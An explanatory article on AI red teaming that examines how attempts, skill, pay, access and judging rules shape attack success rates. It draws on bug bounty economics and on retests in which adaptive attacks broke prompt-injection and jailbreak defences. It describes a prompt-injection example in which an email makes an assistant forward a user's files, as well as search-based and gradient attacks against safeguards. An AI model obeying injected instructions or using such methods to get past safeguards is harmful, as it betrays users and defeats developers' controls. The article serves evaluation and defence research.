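# How attacker incentives and effort shape measured robustness in AI red teaming

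## What a robustness figure measures

AI red teaming tests an AI system by having people or programs try to make it fail, as an adversary would. It is done by academic researchers, government bodies and the companies that build large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Some of this work is exploratory, where a tester finds a flaw and the developer repairs it. Much of it produces a number, such as the share of attacks that succeeded, the hours an expert needed to find an attack that worked, or the dollars spent per success. People then quote the number as a measure of the system's robustness, which *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines as behaving safely in a wide range of circumstances, including deliberate attack.

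An attack success rate depends on both the attacker and the system. A more patient or better-informed attacker can raise it even if the system hasn't changed.

### Basic terms

A safeguard is any measure for stopping harmful use of a model. Developers train models to refuse certain requests, and some add a classifier, a separate program that reads requests or answers and blocks the dangerous ones. The UK's AI Security Institute calls these system safeguards in *Principles for safeguard evaluation*, since they apply to people who already have access to the model. Access safeguards instead prevent dangerous people from getting access. Robustness figures mostly concern system safeguards.

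A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards. The attacker is the user, who wants something the developer has decided to withhold. Many jailbreaks work for one request but fail for the next. A universal jailbreak works across a wide range of forbidden requests, and developers worry about it more because an attacker can reuse it instead of starting again with each new question. Whether an attack also works on models other than the one it was found on is a separate property. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US standards agency NIST, calls this transferability.

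Prompt injection means placing instructions in an AI system's input, often in material it reads for a user, to divert it from its task. An assistant that summarises email might open a message containing an order to forward the user's private files, and obey it. Vassilev and colleagues explain that this weakness arises because a language model receives data and instructions through the same channel. The victim is often the user, who may never see the attack.

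### Attempts and goals

An attempt is one try at attacking one system, usually a single query if the attack is automated. A goal is one specified harmful behaviour that the attacker has to get the system to produce. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of attempts that succeed, or the share of goals achieved.

Suppose testers make 100 attempts at each of 10 goals, and 30 of the 1,000 attempts succeed, with at least one success on every goal. The attack success rate (ASR) is 3% per attempt and 100% per goal. The 3% helps a company estimate how many harmful answers a given volume of similar attacks would produce, while the 100% indicates that an attacker willing to try 100 times can expect to succeed. If all 30 successes had been on a single goal, the ASR per attempt would still be 3%, but the ASR per goal would be 10%.

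Published work uses both denominators. Franco (2026) states that the rates in *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* are shares of attempts. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) treat the rate as a share of goals in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, and point out that its name suggests otherwise. They also found that papers often define the term ambiguously and omit the calculation from their published code.

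If each attempt at a goal succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in K attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^K. With p at 3% and K at 100, that chance is 95%. Help Net Security's *Attackers keep finding new ways to fool AI* puts the success rate of prompt injection at about 50% when attackers get ten attempts, which would correspond to roughly 7% for a single attempt if all attempts were equally likely to succeed. But attempts usually differ in their chance of success, which changes the result. Suppose 6% of attempts succeed on half the goals and none succeed on the other half. The average is still 3% per attempt, but with 100 attempts per goal, attackers now achieve only about 50% of the goals. Converting between the rate per attempt and the rate per goal therefore requires knowing how the successes were spread across goals.

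Chouldechova and colleagues showed how much repetition alone can raise the measured success rate. They sent 160 supposedly harmful requests, without any jailbreak, to an older open model, Llama 2 7B Chat. They repeated each request 50 times at a setting that makes answers more random. For 83% of the requests, at least one answer counted as a success. An earlier comparison of 17 jailbreak methods reported 88% for the best one, also from about 50 tries. The two studies used different judges, so the five-point gap means little, but much of the success credited to the jailbreak may have come from the number of attempts.

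### What counts as a success

Someone also has to decide whether an answer was harmful enough to count, and on large tests the judge is usually another AI model. Franco had five models from five companies judge the same answers from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. If one vote is enough to count an answer as harmful, the ASR per attempt is 10.39%. It falls to 5.76% if four judges must agree and to 1.37% if all five must. The choice of rule also changes which model looks safer. Opus 4.8 does worse than the later Claude Fable 5.1 under the one-vote rule (10.39% against 9.91%) but better under the four-vote rule (5.76% against 8.19%).

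Judges also make mistakes, at rates that can differ between systems. Let a be the true success rate, h the share of real successes that the judge recognises, and f the share of failures that it wrongly counts as successes. The measured rate is then, on average, h × a + f × (1 − a). Chouldechova and colleagues give the example of two systems against which attacks truly succeed half the time, and a judge that labels 80% of each system's answers correctly. Because the mix of missed successes and false successes differs between the systems, the measured rate is 46% for one and 60% for the other.

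A high attack success rate is weak evidence of danger if few of the test requests are clearly harmful. When the same researchers read ten "harmful" requests about political activity from a published test set, they found only one that would clearly break OpenAI's policy if a model complied. Seven were borderline and two were harmless.

### What the attacker brings

With the system, the goals and the judge all fixed, six inputs on the attacker's side can still move the figure.

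Measured robustness depends partly on how long attackers have, because they read refusals, form ideas about what the safeguard reacts to, and revise. A flaw that takes 40 hours to find will not appear in a 10-hour test. Testers can report the time needed directly as time to jailbreak, the expert working time spent before someone finds a jailbreak that meets a stated standard. The hours are often estimates. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), for example, inferred them from usage logs and checked the result against a survey of participants.

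The **number of attempts** is distinct from time, since a program can make thousands of attempts while a person thinks about one. More attempts never lower the rate per goal, but they can have diminishing returns. In Franco's automated tests, most successes came within the first one or two rounds of revision. But one of his two iterative methods stopped after three rounds, so its results don't show what a much longer search would have found.

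Measured robustness depends partly on the attacker's skill, which varies widely among both people and attacking programs. Franco used one attacker model against Opus 4.8 and Fable 5, then a newer one months later against Fable 5.1. He warns that a stronger attacker would inflate the later figure even if the target were no different, and he did not rerun the older models to check. Subject knowledge also matters. A tester with a chemistry degree can tell a useful answer from plausible nonsense and knows what to ask next.

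**Pay or other motive.** Pay acts mostly through the other inputs, by affecting who takes part, how long they persist and whether they report what they find. The payment rule also affects which attacks people look for. The bounty programme in *Constitutional Classifiers* offered up to $15,000 per report and paid more when a jailbreak answered more of the target questions, which made a broad technique worth more than a narrow one. Real attackers may want a particular harmful answer or a reputation, and test organisers cannot easily reproduce those motives.

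An attacker who knows how a defence works can revise their attack to target the defence's weak points. This is called an adaptive attack. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025), an automated search got past one defence 76% of the time with no information about it, and 95% of the time with full knowledge of its design.

**Access.** Nasr and colleagues separate attackers who can inspect a model's internal workings from those who see only its output, with or without the probabilities the model assigned to its words. Prompt injection instead requires control over a web page, document or message that the system will read. A test can also be harsher than reality if it gives attackers more access than they would have in practice. For example, a provider may ban a suspicious user after a few dozen attempts. Franco tested models without the monitoring and output filters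 of a finished product, and expects those safeguards to reduce attackers' success in practice.

An attack budget is the amount an attacker may spend, counted in attempts, hours, computation or money. Money seems the natural common unit, though a cost figure still depends on what the spending is divided by. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports the average cost of a universal jailbreak, which is total spending divided by the number found, and explains that this average can mislead because an attacker may need only one. If testers spend $9,000 finding their first jailbreak and another $1,000 on 99 slight variants, the average is $100, but an attacker starting from nothing would pay closer to $9,000. The paper therefore also estimates what one universal jailbreak would cost an attacker.

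This makes trends harder to interpret. The second key update of the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) noted that success rates for prompt injection had been declining. Better model training would produce such a decline. Success rates would also fall on a static evaluation, which replays a fixed set of known attacks, if developers had trained their models on those attacks while real attackers moved on to others.

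### When nobody finds a jailbreak

Finding no jailbreak is the most reassuring result a red team can report, and also the hardest to interpret. It has three possible explanations, and more than one can be true at once.

The system may be strong, meaning that capable people with enough time, judged by a fair standard, failed to break it because no jailbreak exists within reach of attackers like them.

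A system may appear robust because the search for attacks was weak. Suppose each attempt has a 3 in 10,000 chance of succeeding. A test of 1,000 independent attempts will find nothing about 74% of the time, while an equally skilled attacker who makes 10,000 will succeed at least once about 95% of the time. A more skilled attacker widens the gap. Vassilev and colleagues warn that current evaluations may miss weaknesses open to people with "more time, resourcing, or luck". Nasr and colleagues conclude that testing can never prove a defence robust. It can only "fail to prove that the defense is broken", and the harder the testers tried, the stronger the evidence that failure provides.

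Or the standard for success may have been narrow. In the tests described in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), participants had to find one strategy that drew detailed answers to all eight target questions, and an answer passed if it earned at least half the score of a model without safeguards. This is a sensible definition of a universal jailbreak, but a technique that draws full answers to only four of the questions fails under it, even if the attacker wanted only those four. An unreliable judge can also count successes as failures. The automated judge in *AI Security Leaderboard* missed 21 of the 85 answers from Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro that human reviewers marked as successes.

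Further work can help separate these explanations. If the same team, with the same budget, quickly breaks a comparable system, its search was probably not too weak. If a second team with more time or better information gets through, the first search was too weak. Testers who keep the full answers can rescore them under a looser standard to check for partial successes. A null result that holds up under these checks is good evidence of strength against that kind of attacker at that date. The AI Security Institute therefore advises developers to name the threat actors they have in mind, and to reassess safeguards regularly after release because new jailbreaks keep appearing.

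### Kinds of evidence

The ideal experiment would keep the system the same and change one factor about the attack at a time. This is fairly easy for the number of attempts when a computer program makes them. It is much harder for pay or skill, because a larger prize attracts different people, who then work longer. Some of the available evidence comes closer to this ideal than the rest.

| Kind of evidence | What it can vary | What makes it hard to read |
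|---|---|---|
| Economic theory and software bug bounties | Pay, and the number of people searching | Ordinary software differs from AI models |
| Retests of published defences | Skill, computation and knowledge of the defence | Several inputs can change together |
| Experiments on attempts and computation | The attack budget of an automated attacker | Programs may not search as people do |
| Prize competitions | The number and variety of attackers | Participants choose how hard to try, and where |
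| Bounties on AI safeguards | Pay, and the standard for earning it | Organisers have to estimate the hours |
| Timed expert testing | Hours of skilled work | Few experts take part, and safeguards change between tests |
| One model before and after release | The whole population of attackers | Many inputs change at once |

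## Economic theory and the record of software bug bounties

A bug bounty pays outsiders for each qualifying flaw they report. Software companies ran bounty programmes for years before anyone offered money for jailbreaks, so these programmes provide the longest record of how pay affects the search for weaknesses. A simple model of one tester's decision helps explain that record by indicating which flaws a larger reward should bring in.

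### When a tester stops searching

A tester finds a certain kind of flaw at an average rate of r per hour, earns a reward R for each one, and values an hour of their own time at w. An hour of searching brings in r × R on average and costs w, so the tester gains from searching only while

r × R > w

If a tester's time is worth $50 an hour and the reward is $15,000 (the most that the *Constitutional Classifiers* bounty offered for one report), the tester gives up on flaws that take more than 300 hours to find on average. A $60,000 reward raises that limit to 1,200 hours. Flaws beyond the limit stay in the system, where an attacker whose time is worth less, or who has more to gain, may still find them. An organiser who offers $15,000 and receives no reports has therefore learned very little about flaws that take 1,000 hours to find.

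Testers seldom know r in advance and have to judge it from their lack of success. A tester might start out thinking it equally likely that the system has no flaw or that it has one they would find at a rate of one per 100 hours. After t fruitless hours, the odds that the flaw exists have fallen from 1 to e^(−t/100). With a $15,000 reward, searching is worthwhile for 69 hours, until the probability drops to one in three and the expected reward per hour is 1/3 × 1/100 × $15,000 = $50. With a $60,000 reward, the tester continues for 240 hours, until the probability is one in twelve. If the flaw does exist, the tester will miss it 50% of the time at the lower reward and 9% of the time at the higher one.

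Bounty income also depends on luck. A tester who finds one flaw per 300 hours on average has a 37% chance of finding nothing in 300 hours. A bounty hunter named Shah, interviewed in UNSW BusinessThink's *When computer hackers turn out to be the good guys*, earned $1,500 from PayPal for eight hours' work, or nearly $190 an hour, but warned that "you could spend many hours finding nothing". People who can't afford to go a long time without a payout will want an expected return well above w.

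Most programmes pay only the first person to report a flaw. If q is the chance that someone else has already reported it, the condition becomes r × R × (1 − q) > w. When q is one half, a $15,000 reward motivates a tester no more than a guaranteed $7,500 would, and the tester's limit falls from 300 hours to 150. Sridhar and Ng (2021), in *Hacking for good*, point out that slow repairs make duplicate reports more likely, because others can find a flaw until the company fixes it. Recruiting more testers also raises q, which gives each of them less reason to keep searching.

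Testers may also enjoy the work or learn from it. If a tester values that at m per hour, the condition becomes r × R + m > w. With m at $40, the same $15,000 reward is enough to motivate a search for flaws as rare as one per 1,500 hours. If m is larger than w, the tester would search without a reward, and a bigger reward can affect only where they look. Reputation comes from finding a flaw rather than from the hours spent looking, so it acts like an addition to R. For a criminal, R would be whatever they could gain by using the flaw, minus the expected cost of getting caught.

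### The cost to break a system

The same comparison of costs and gains can be used to measure security in money. Anderson, in *Why Information Security is Hard*, argued in 2001 that perverse incentives cause at least as much insecurity as technical shortcomings do. Schechter (2002), in *Quantitatively Differentiating System Security*, proposed rating a system by its cost to break, which he defined as the lowest expected cost for anyone to discover and exploit a vulnerability in it. He took the idea from cryptographers, who estimate what an adversary would have to spend on the best tools and techniques. A system that costs at least $1,000 to break is strong enough to protect $100 from a thief who wants money, unless, Schechter adds, the thief can spread the cost over ten or more thefts.

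In the stopping rule, the expected cost of finding a flaw is w/r, and a tester searches when the reward R is higher than that. Rewards can therefore put limits on the cost to break. Schechter suggests setting an upper limit by paying for the first working exploit reported. A criminal could have bought it at the same price, so the cost to break can't be higher than the amount paid. A company can set a lower limit by offering a fixed reward for every new flaw, repairing each one, and continuing until reports stop. Anyone who could find another flaw for less than the reward would have had reason to report it.

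A reward that starts too high wastes money on easy flaws. Schechter proposes starting low and raising the reward over time. *Bug Auctions* (Ozment, 2004) analyses this scheme as an auction with one buyer and many sellers. In Ozment's example, the reward starts at $100, grows by $1 a day until someone claims it, and then returns to $100. A tester who has found a flaw can wait for a higher reward, but risks losing it if a rival reports the flaw first. Ozment treats the size of an unclaimed reward as a lower limit on the cost to break, but only an approximate one, because testers also weigh the trouble and risk of reporting.

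The lower limit holds only if capable people knew about the offer, looked for flaws, and preferred the reward to their alternatives. Ozment acknowledges that a company won't hear about a flaw if it is worth more on the black market or if its finder would rather use it. Bounty data provide weak evidence of this. Sridhar and Ng found that companies in finance, retail and healthcare received fewer valid reports than others. That would fit a theory held by Alex Stamos, Facebook's former chief security officer, that hackers report flaws more readily when the flaws are hard to make money from in other ways. But the differences were not statistically significant at the usual 5% level, and better defences at those companies would produce the same pattern.

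### What each way of paying rewards

Testers paid by the hour lose no money by pursuing attacks that seldom succeed, so an organiser can pay them to look for flaws of any rarity. If they find nothing, the organiser still knows how many hours they searched. But the organiser bears all the risk and has to choose and supervise the testers, whose pay does not depend on how well they work.

When testers are paid per finding, the organiser pays nothing for failed searches, and people it would never have thought to hire can take part. Testers look first for the flaws with the highest r × R, which at a flat price are the easiest ones. They can also gain by splitting one discovery into several reports, or by submitting doubtful reports in the hope that some are accepted. Paying more for severe flaws helps to the extent that severe flaws are also rare.

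A winner-takes-all prize rewards being better or faster than the other contestants, so effort depends on how many there are. In a simple model, each contestant's chance of winning equals their share of the total effort. If n equal contestants compete for a prize P, each does best by putting in effort worth P × (n − 1)/n². With a $60,000 prize and time worth $50 an hour, two contestants would work 300 hours each, or 600 in total. Ten would work 108 hours each, or 1,080 in total. More contestants therefore search longer in total, but each searches less deeply, and they could miss a flaw that takes one person 200 hours of connected work to find. Contestants also have reason to keep partial discoveries to themselves, and those who expect to lose may not enter.

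Companies can combine these methods. Sridhar and Ng describe Google paying established hackers a retainer for regular participation, with bonuses for what they find.

### Browser bounties and HackerOne

*An Empirical Study of Vulnerability Rewards Programs* (Finifter, Akhawe and Wagner, 2013) compared the bounty programs for two web browsers over three years. Google spent about $580,000 on 501 findings in Chrome, roughly $1,160 each, while Mozilla spent about $570,000 on 190 findings in Firefox, roughly $3,000 each. Mozilla paid a flat $3,000 per finding and Google paid from $500 to $10,000, according to Infopackets' *Google, Mozilla Save Cash with Bug Bounty Programs*.

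The programme with the lower average payment received more reports, perhaps because the chance of earning $10,000 attracted people whom the average payment would not have. But the browsers also differed in their code, and Finifter and colleagues believe that a difference in architecture explains why Firefox had far more critical flaws. Comparing two programmes that differ in so many ways can't isolate the effect of pay. The study is better evidence that bounties are cheap. Outside reporters accounted for 28% of the repaired flaws in Chrome's security advisories and 24% of those in Firefox's. Network Computing put the average daily cost of the rewards at $485 for Chrome and $658 for Firefox, compared with about $500 for a single in-house developer. Most people who earned a reward earned only one, so few can have been making a living from bounties.

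*Given Enough Eyeballs, All Bugs Are Shallow?* (Maillart, Zhao and colleagues, 2016) focuses mainly on the number of searchers, using data from 35 public programmes on HackerOne, a platform that hosts bounties for other organisations. The number of flaws found in a programme grew as the number of researchers to the power 1.10, so doubling the number of researchers was associated with about 2.1 times as many flaws. But each researcher found only a limited number in any one programme. Maillart and colleagues favour the explanation that each researcher has a particular set of skills and soon runs out of flaws that those skills can find.

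They also estimated how a researcher's expected payoff changes with k, the number of flaws already found. Within a single programme, the total reward grew as k^1.40, but the probability of finding that many flaws fell as k^−1.85. The expected payoff therefore falls as k^−0.45, and at the tenth flaw it is about 35% of what it was at the first. Across all programmes together, the expected payoff rises slightly, as k^0.19, so researchers do better by switching programmes than by continuing to search the same one. Discoveries in a typical programme peaked within weeks of launch. A decline in reports is therefore hard to interpret, because the software may have become safer or researchers may have left for easier targets.

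Researchers disagree about whether new programmes draw searchers away from existing ones. Maillart and colleagues found that each programme launched in a given month was associated with about 1.2 fewer reports to each existing programme. Sridhar and Ng object that companies may join the platform because existing programmes are doing well, which would distort the comparison. To address this, they used the number of publicly reported data breaches, which might push companies to start a bounty without directly affecting hackers' work elsewhere. They found no significant effect of new programmes on existing ones. They confirmed, however, that programmes receive fewer valid reports as they age. Programmes at the 75th percentile of age received 2.56 fewer reports a month than those at the 25th, a large gap given a median of four.

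Sridhar and Ng were also the first to estimate the price elasticity of hackers' reports, which is the percentage change in reports divided by the percentage change in reward. They used more than 3,800 monthly observations of public and private HackerOne programmes from August 2014 to January 2020. The elasticity was between 0.1 and 0.2 at the median, so a company that paid 10% more could expect only 1% to 2% more valid reports. They conclude that hackers work largely for experience, reputation or altruistic reasons.

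That estimate is probably too low, as Sridhar and Ng acknowledge, because they had no measure of how serious each flaw was. A reward that doubles the number of critical reports may barely change the total number of reports. The breach data also accounted only for the timing of new programmes, and reward levels were still not random. If companies raise rewards when reports are drying up, higher rewards will look less effective than they are. HackerOne's managers told Sridhar and Ng that beginners care least about the size of the reward and that the best hackers, who have other options, care more.

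### Google's 2024 reward increase

*Incentives and Outcomes in Bug Bounties* is the study that comes closest to isolating the effect of pay. Wang, Banchio and colleagues (2025), most of whom worked at Google, studied the company's main bounty programme, which raised its rewards in July 2024 after hardly changing them since 2013. The maximum for Tier 0, the products where a flaw would have global impact, rose from $31,337 to $101,010. A tester whose time is worth $50 an hour could then spend about 2,020 hours on a flaw before the time was worth more than the maximum reward, up from about 630. Rewards for Tier 3, the lowest tier, stayed the same.

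Wang and colleagues compared the 18 months before the increase with the six months from July 2024. They studied 957 distinct flaws reported by 487 researchers, and used 367 flaws from two Google programmes that kept their old price lists as a comparison. They knew of no major reward changes at competing programmes in that period, and AI tools for writing bug reports were not yet widespread.

| Flaws reported | Per month before | Per month after | Elasticity (95% interval) |
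|---|---|---|---|
| All | 35.4 | 48.3 | 0.21 (0.09 to 0.45) |
| High or critical severity | 9.9 | 15.3 | 0.24 (0.08 to 0.58) |
| High merit (reports of exceptional quality) | 1.5 | 4.7 | 1.34 (0.36 to 5.39) |
| Tier 0 | about 0.3 | about 3.3 | 7.24 (2.20 to 32.44) |

Total reports rose by 37%, while Tier 0 reports rose roughly tenfold. The stopping rule predicts this pattern. Easy flaws were already worth finding at the old price, so paying more for them would add little, but hard flaws in important products became worth the hours for the first time. The overall elasticity of 0.21 is close to the HackerOne estimate, which suggests that overall elasticity can be low even when the most important reports increase sharply.

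The size of the response is much less certain. Tier 0 flaws were so rare before the change that the interval runs from 2 to 32. Wang and colleagues also tested for a sudden jump in July 2024 beyond any existing trend. They found a jump of 2.3 flaws a month for Tier 0 but could not distinguish the jump in the total from zero. Google launched a separate bounty for its cloud products in October 2024, which may have attracted attention of its own. When the researchers excluded cloud flaws, the rise in the total disappeared, but the rises in Tier 0 and high-merit reports remained.

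Another weakness of the elasticities is that Wang and colleagues divided by the change in the average amount Google actually paid per flaw, which depends on the mix of flaws as well as the price list. The average payment rose by 76% even in the two programmes whose price lists did not change. The counts are therefore more trustworthy, but they rely on Google's own reviewers to label each flaw, so a change in how the reviewers do this could look like a change in what researchers found.

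The extra reports came from both existing researchers and newcomers. Researchers who had taken part before the increase contributed a larger share of the Tier 0 and high-merit flaws after it, which suggests that they could have found such flaws earlier but had not thought it worth the effort. The number of newcomers per month stayed about the same, but a small group of them were unusually productive. Wang and colleagues distinguish professionals, who treat bounties as income, from people who come across a flaw while using a product. The latter have spent no time searching, so a reward only has to compensate them for writing the report. A higher reward can therefore bring in much stronger attackers even if the number of participants stays the same.

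### Bounties in 2026

AI tools have since changed several terms in the stopping rule. With a tool that makes searching ten times faster, a flaw that took 3,000 hours to find takes 300, so a $15,000 reward becomes enough to justify the search. If everyone has the tool, the chance that someone else reports the flaw first also rises. And when a program can write a plausible report for $1, submitting one for a $250 reward is profitable on average if the chance of acceptance is above 0.4%.

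The code-hosting company GitHub ran into the last of these problems. GitHub's *Raising the bar* describes a sharp increase in reports with no working demonstration or no real effect on security, and mentions that some other companies have closed their programmes. GitHub still welcomes AI-assisted research if a person has checked the result. For reports that lead to small improvements but reveal no significant risk, it now sends branded merchandise instead of cash.

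In July 2026, GitHub went further and split its bounty into public and invitation-only tiers (GitHub, 2026). The public tier pays a fixed $250 for a low-severity flaw, $2,000 for medium, $5,000 for high and $10,000 for critical. Invited researchers receive $1,000, $7,500, $20,000 and at least $30,000 for the same grades. Researchers earn an invitation by reporting one critical flaw, two high, four medium or seven low. Those without a track record on HackerOne can make up to four submissions at first.

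If their time is worth $50 an hour, a member of the public would stop looking for critical flaws once finding one took more than 200 hours on average, while an invited researcher would continue even if it took 600 hours or more. For a newcomer, though, a first critical flaw is worth more than $10,000 because it also brings access to the higher rates. The limit on submissions discourages mass guessing without reducing the reward for a real discovery. However, it also gives a capable stranger fewer tries, and in Google's data a few productive strangers mattered a good deal.

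OpenAI has spent more to attract researchers. ITPro's *OpenAI announces five-fold increase in bug bounty reward* reports that the company raised its maximum security bounty from $20,000 to $100,000 in March 2025. *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that in November 2026 it kept that ceiling for the base payment but raised the amounts below it. The midpoints of the payment ranges for medium, high and critical flaws more than quadrupled on average. A critical flaw in a core product such as ChatGPT can now earn a base payment of up to $30,000, and bonuses for report quality and loyalty can bring the total for an exceptional one to $172,000.

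It is too early to know how either company's change has affected the flaws that researchers report. OpenAI's change will be hard to evaluate even with more time, because its engineers now use the company's own models to look for flaws and may remove the easier ones before outsiders search. OpenAI also applied the new rates to reports already awaiting a decision and topped up awards from the previous 30 days. Researchers had done that work under the old rates, so a comparison like the one Wang and colleagues made would have to date each report by when the researcher searched for the flaw.

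### From software flaws to jailbreaks

The stopping rule applies to AI models with little change because it depends on the attacker's time rather than the target. A jailbreaker also has to decide whether another hour is worthwhile, and a low reward will leave the rarest jailbreaks unfound. Google's experience suggests that higher rewards should affect which jailbreaks people report more than how many they report. Schechter's warning about spreading costs matters even more for models. A universal jailbreak that costs $9,000 to find costs $9 per answer if the attacker uses it for 1,000 forbidden requests.

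The rules of a bounty also affect what a lack of reports means. GitHub generally treats prompt injection through material that a user chose to give an AI tool as the user's responsibility, not a breach of GitHub's security. Few people will spend long looking for something that earns them nothing, so a lack of such reports would be no evidence that the attack is difficult.

The comparison with software weakens because model flaws are harder to repair. Schechter's lower limit requires the company to fix each reported flaw until the reports stop, which works for software because a patch usually stops everyone from exploiting that flaw. When OpenAI opened its first bounty in 2023, it excluded model safety issues, saying they are "not individual, discrete bugs that can be directly fixed", as quoted in TechRadar's *OpenAI will give researchers up to 20k for finding security flaws*. A developer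 can block the exact wording of a jailbreak, but a reworded version may still work, and a broader block may also stop legitimate requests. Retraining the model can fix one weakness but introduce another. OpenAI has since softened its position and launched a separate bounty for safety and abuse problems, including ones that don't qualify as security vulnerabilities (OpenAI, 2026).

Jailbreaks are also harder to count than software bugs. Google's reviewers merge reports of the same underlying problem, and they can usually identify the code responsible. Nobody can identify the equivalent place in a language model, so the organiser's rule determines whether two differently worded jailbreaks count as one finding or two. That rule affects the number of reports, the payments and any average cost per jailbreak. A jailbreak may also work on only some attempts, whereas a software exploit is usually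 expected to work reliably before anyone pays for it.

Cost to break can still be a useful measure despite these difficulties, since it depends on the cheapest successful attack and not on a full list of flaws. In *Risk Under Pressure*, Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026) make this case for language models by comparing a model that complies with a harmful request immediately with one that refuses nine times and complies on the tenth. With a budget of ten attempts, the attack success rate (ASR) per goal is 100% for both, though the second took ten times as many attempts to break. They propose measuring the computation an attacker uses before succeeding, and argue that developers should aim to make attacks too expensive for realistic adversaries rather than impossible.

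## Published defences retested by adaptive attackers

Researchers who propose a defence for a language model usually publish an attack success rate, often close to zero. Most of these figures come from static evaluations. Other researchers have since retested many of these defences with adaptive attacks. The defence stays the same in these retests while the attacker changes, so they show fairly directly how much a robustness figure depends on the attacker.

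### Static and adaptive tests

A static evaluation reports the share of goals that one fixed attack achieves against a defence, or the highest share achieved by any attack on a short list. An adaptive evaluation looks for the highest share among all the attacks a tester can find within an attack budget, using the system's response to each attempt as a guide. The adaptive result should not be lower than the static one, because the tester can always fall back on the static evaluation's attacks. It can be far higher if the defence stops those attacks for a reason that doesn't apply to others.

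A defence built from known attacks can easily score well on similar attacks by detecting only their common features. Suppose a filter learns from 1,000 old injections, most of which look like urgent orders. It can score well on another 1,000 from the same collection just by flagging urgent orders, without identifying whose instructions the system should follow.

Chen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues (2025), in *Meta-SecAlign*, documented a shortcut of this kind in SecAlign, an earlier method for training models to ignore injected instructions. SecAlign's training examples put the injected instruction at the end of the data, so the model learned to ignore whatever instruction came last, even when it was the real user's. Chen and colleagues measured the effect on AgentDojo, a simulated environment where an AI agent uses tools such as email to carry out a user's tasks while reading text that may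 contain an injection. Varying the position of the injections during training raised the share of legitimate tasks the agent completed from 15.5% to 84.5%.

Static tests can also rank defences in the wrong order. *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training* (2026) compares two training methods on the open model GPT-OSS-20B. An adaptive attacker succeeded 57.4% of the time against the method that did better on static tests, and 37.0% of the time against the other.

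### The precedent of image classifiers

Researchers first learned that published defences can fail against adaptive attackers by studying image classifiers, programs that label what a picture shows. *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*, a talk on that history, gives the example of a classifier that recognised a tabby cat with 88% confidence, then labelled an almost identical picture guacamole with 99% confidence. Many people proposed defences against such altered images, and in 2017 Carlini and Wagner bypassed ten methods of detecting them. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defences from a single conference and found that seven relied on hiding the information an attacker uses to calculate which small changes would fool the classifier. The classifiers were still vulnerable, and the researchers developed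 attacks that did not need the hidden information. Tramèr and colleagues broke thirteen more defences in 2020, although the inventors of those defences had already tested them with adaptive attacks, which shows that an adaptive test can still be weak.

In *yet another broken defense*, Carlini (2024) described an image defence that a leading security conference had just accepted. He changed one line of its evaluation code, which contained a bug, and the classifier's accuracy fell to 0%. The inventors then added a new component, which he broke with another one-line change.

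### The agent-hijacking tests of January 2025

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, reported a similar retest of an AI agent in *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* (January 2025). The agent used Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then among the best models at resisting the attacks built into AgentDojo. CAISI staff and red teamers from the UK's AI Security Institute wrote new attacks using a random sample of tasks from a simulated workplace, then tried them on other tasks from the same workplace. The strongest existing attack succeeded on 11% of attempts and the strongest new one on 81%. The new attacks also worked in three other simulated environments, so they were not tailored only to the workplace.

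CAISI separately measured the effect of repeating the same attack. Across five malicious goals, the average success rate rose from 57% with one attempt at each goal to 80% with 25. This increase was smaller than the one from switching to new attacks with a single attempt, but the two comparisons used different goals, and a rate that starts at 57% has less room to rise.

### Twelve defences retested

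In early 2025, Zhan and colleagues tested eight language-model defences against prompt injection and bypassed each one more than half the time, according to *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026). Nasr and colleagues, whose group included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, released the largest retest in October 2025 and published it at the USENIX Security conference in 2026. They tested twelve defences, and their attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. Most of the twelve had reported attack success rates near zero in their original evaluations.

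The defences used four different approaches:

- **Added text.** Spotlighting marks which text comes from an untrusted source. Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after that text. RPO adds a passage that its inventors optimised to resist jailbreaks.
- **Further training.** Circuit Breakers trains a model to resist jailbreaks, while StruQ and Meta-SecAlign train it to ignore instructions found in data.
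- **Filters.** Protect AI's detector, PromptGuard, PIGuard and Google's Model Armor are separate classifiers that look for attacks.
- **Secret checks.** Data Sentinel and MELON run a hidden test that an attacker supposedly can't anticipate.

Nasr and colleagues used four families of attack, choosing the ones that suited each defence. Gradient-based attacks use a model's internal workings to calculate which changes to a text would help the attack. Reinforcement learning trains an attacking model by rewarding it for progress. In search-based attacks, a language model proposes variations, gets feedback on each, and builds on the best. People also attacked many of the defences by hand in a contest with $20,000 in prizes.

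The most detailed results come from the search-based attack, which had up to 800 attempts at each of about 80 AgentDojo scenarios. Each scenario pairs a user's task with one malicious goal. The environment checks directly whether the agent carried out the malicious action, so these results don't depend on an AI judge. The table gives the percentage of goals achieved against two commercial models and the median number of attempts in the searches that succeeded.

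| Defence | Gemini 2.5 Pro, static | Gemini 2.5 Pro, search | Median attempts, Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-5 Mini, static | GPT-5 Mini, search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 13 | 0% | 75% |
| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 14 | 0% | 47% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 21% | 95% | 14 | 0% | 69% |
| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 30 | 0% | 81% |
| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 21 | 0% | 75% |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 22 | 0% | 56% |
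| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 46 | 0% | 49% |
| MELON | 0% | 89% | 20 | 0% | 71% |

GPT-5 Mini resisted every static attack even without a defence. Testing a new defence on that model with the standard AgentDojo attack would therefore have shown a 0% attack success rate whether or not the defence had any effect. On Gemini 2.5 Pro, Spotlighting barely improved even the result against static attacks.

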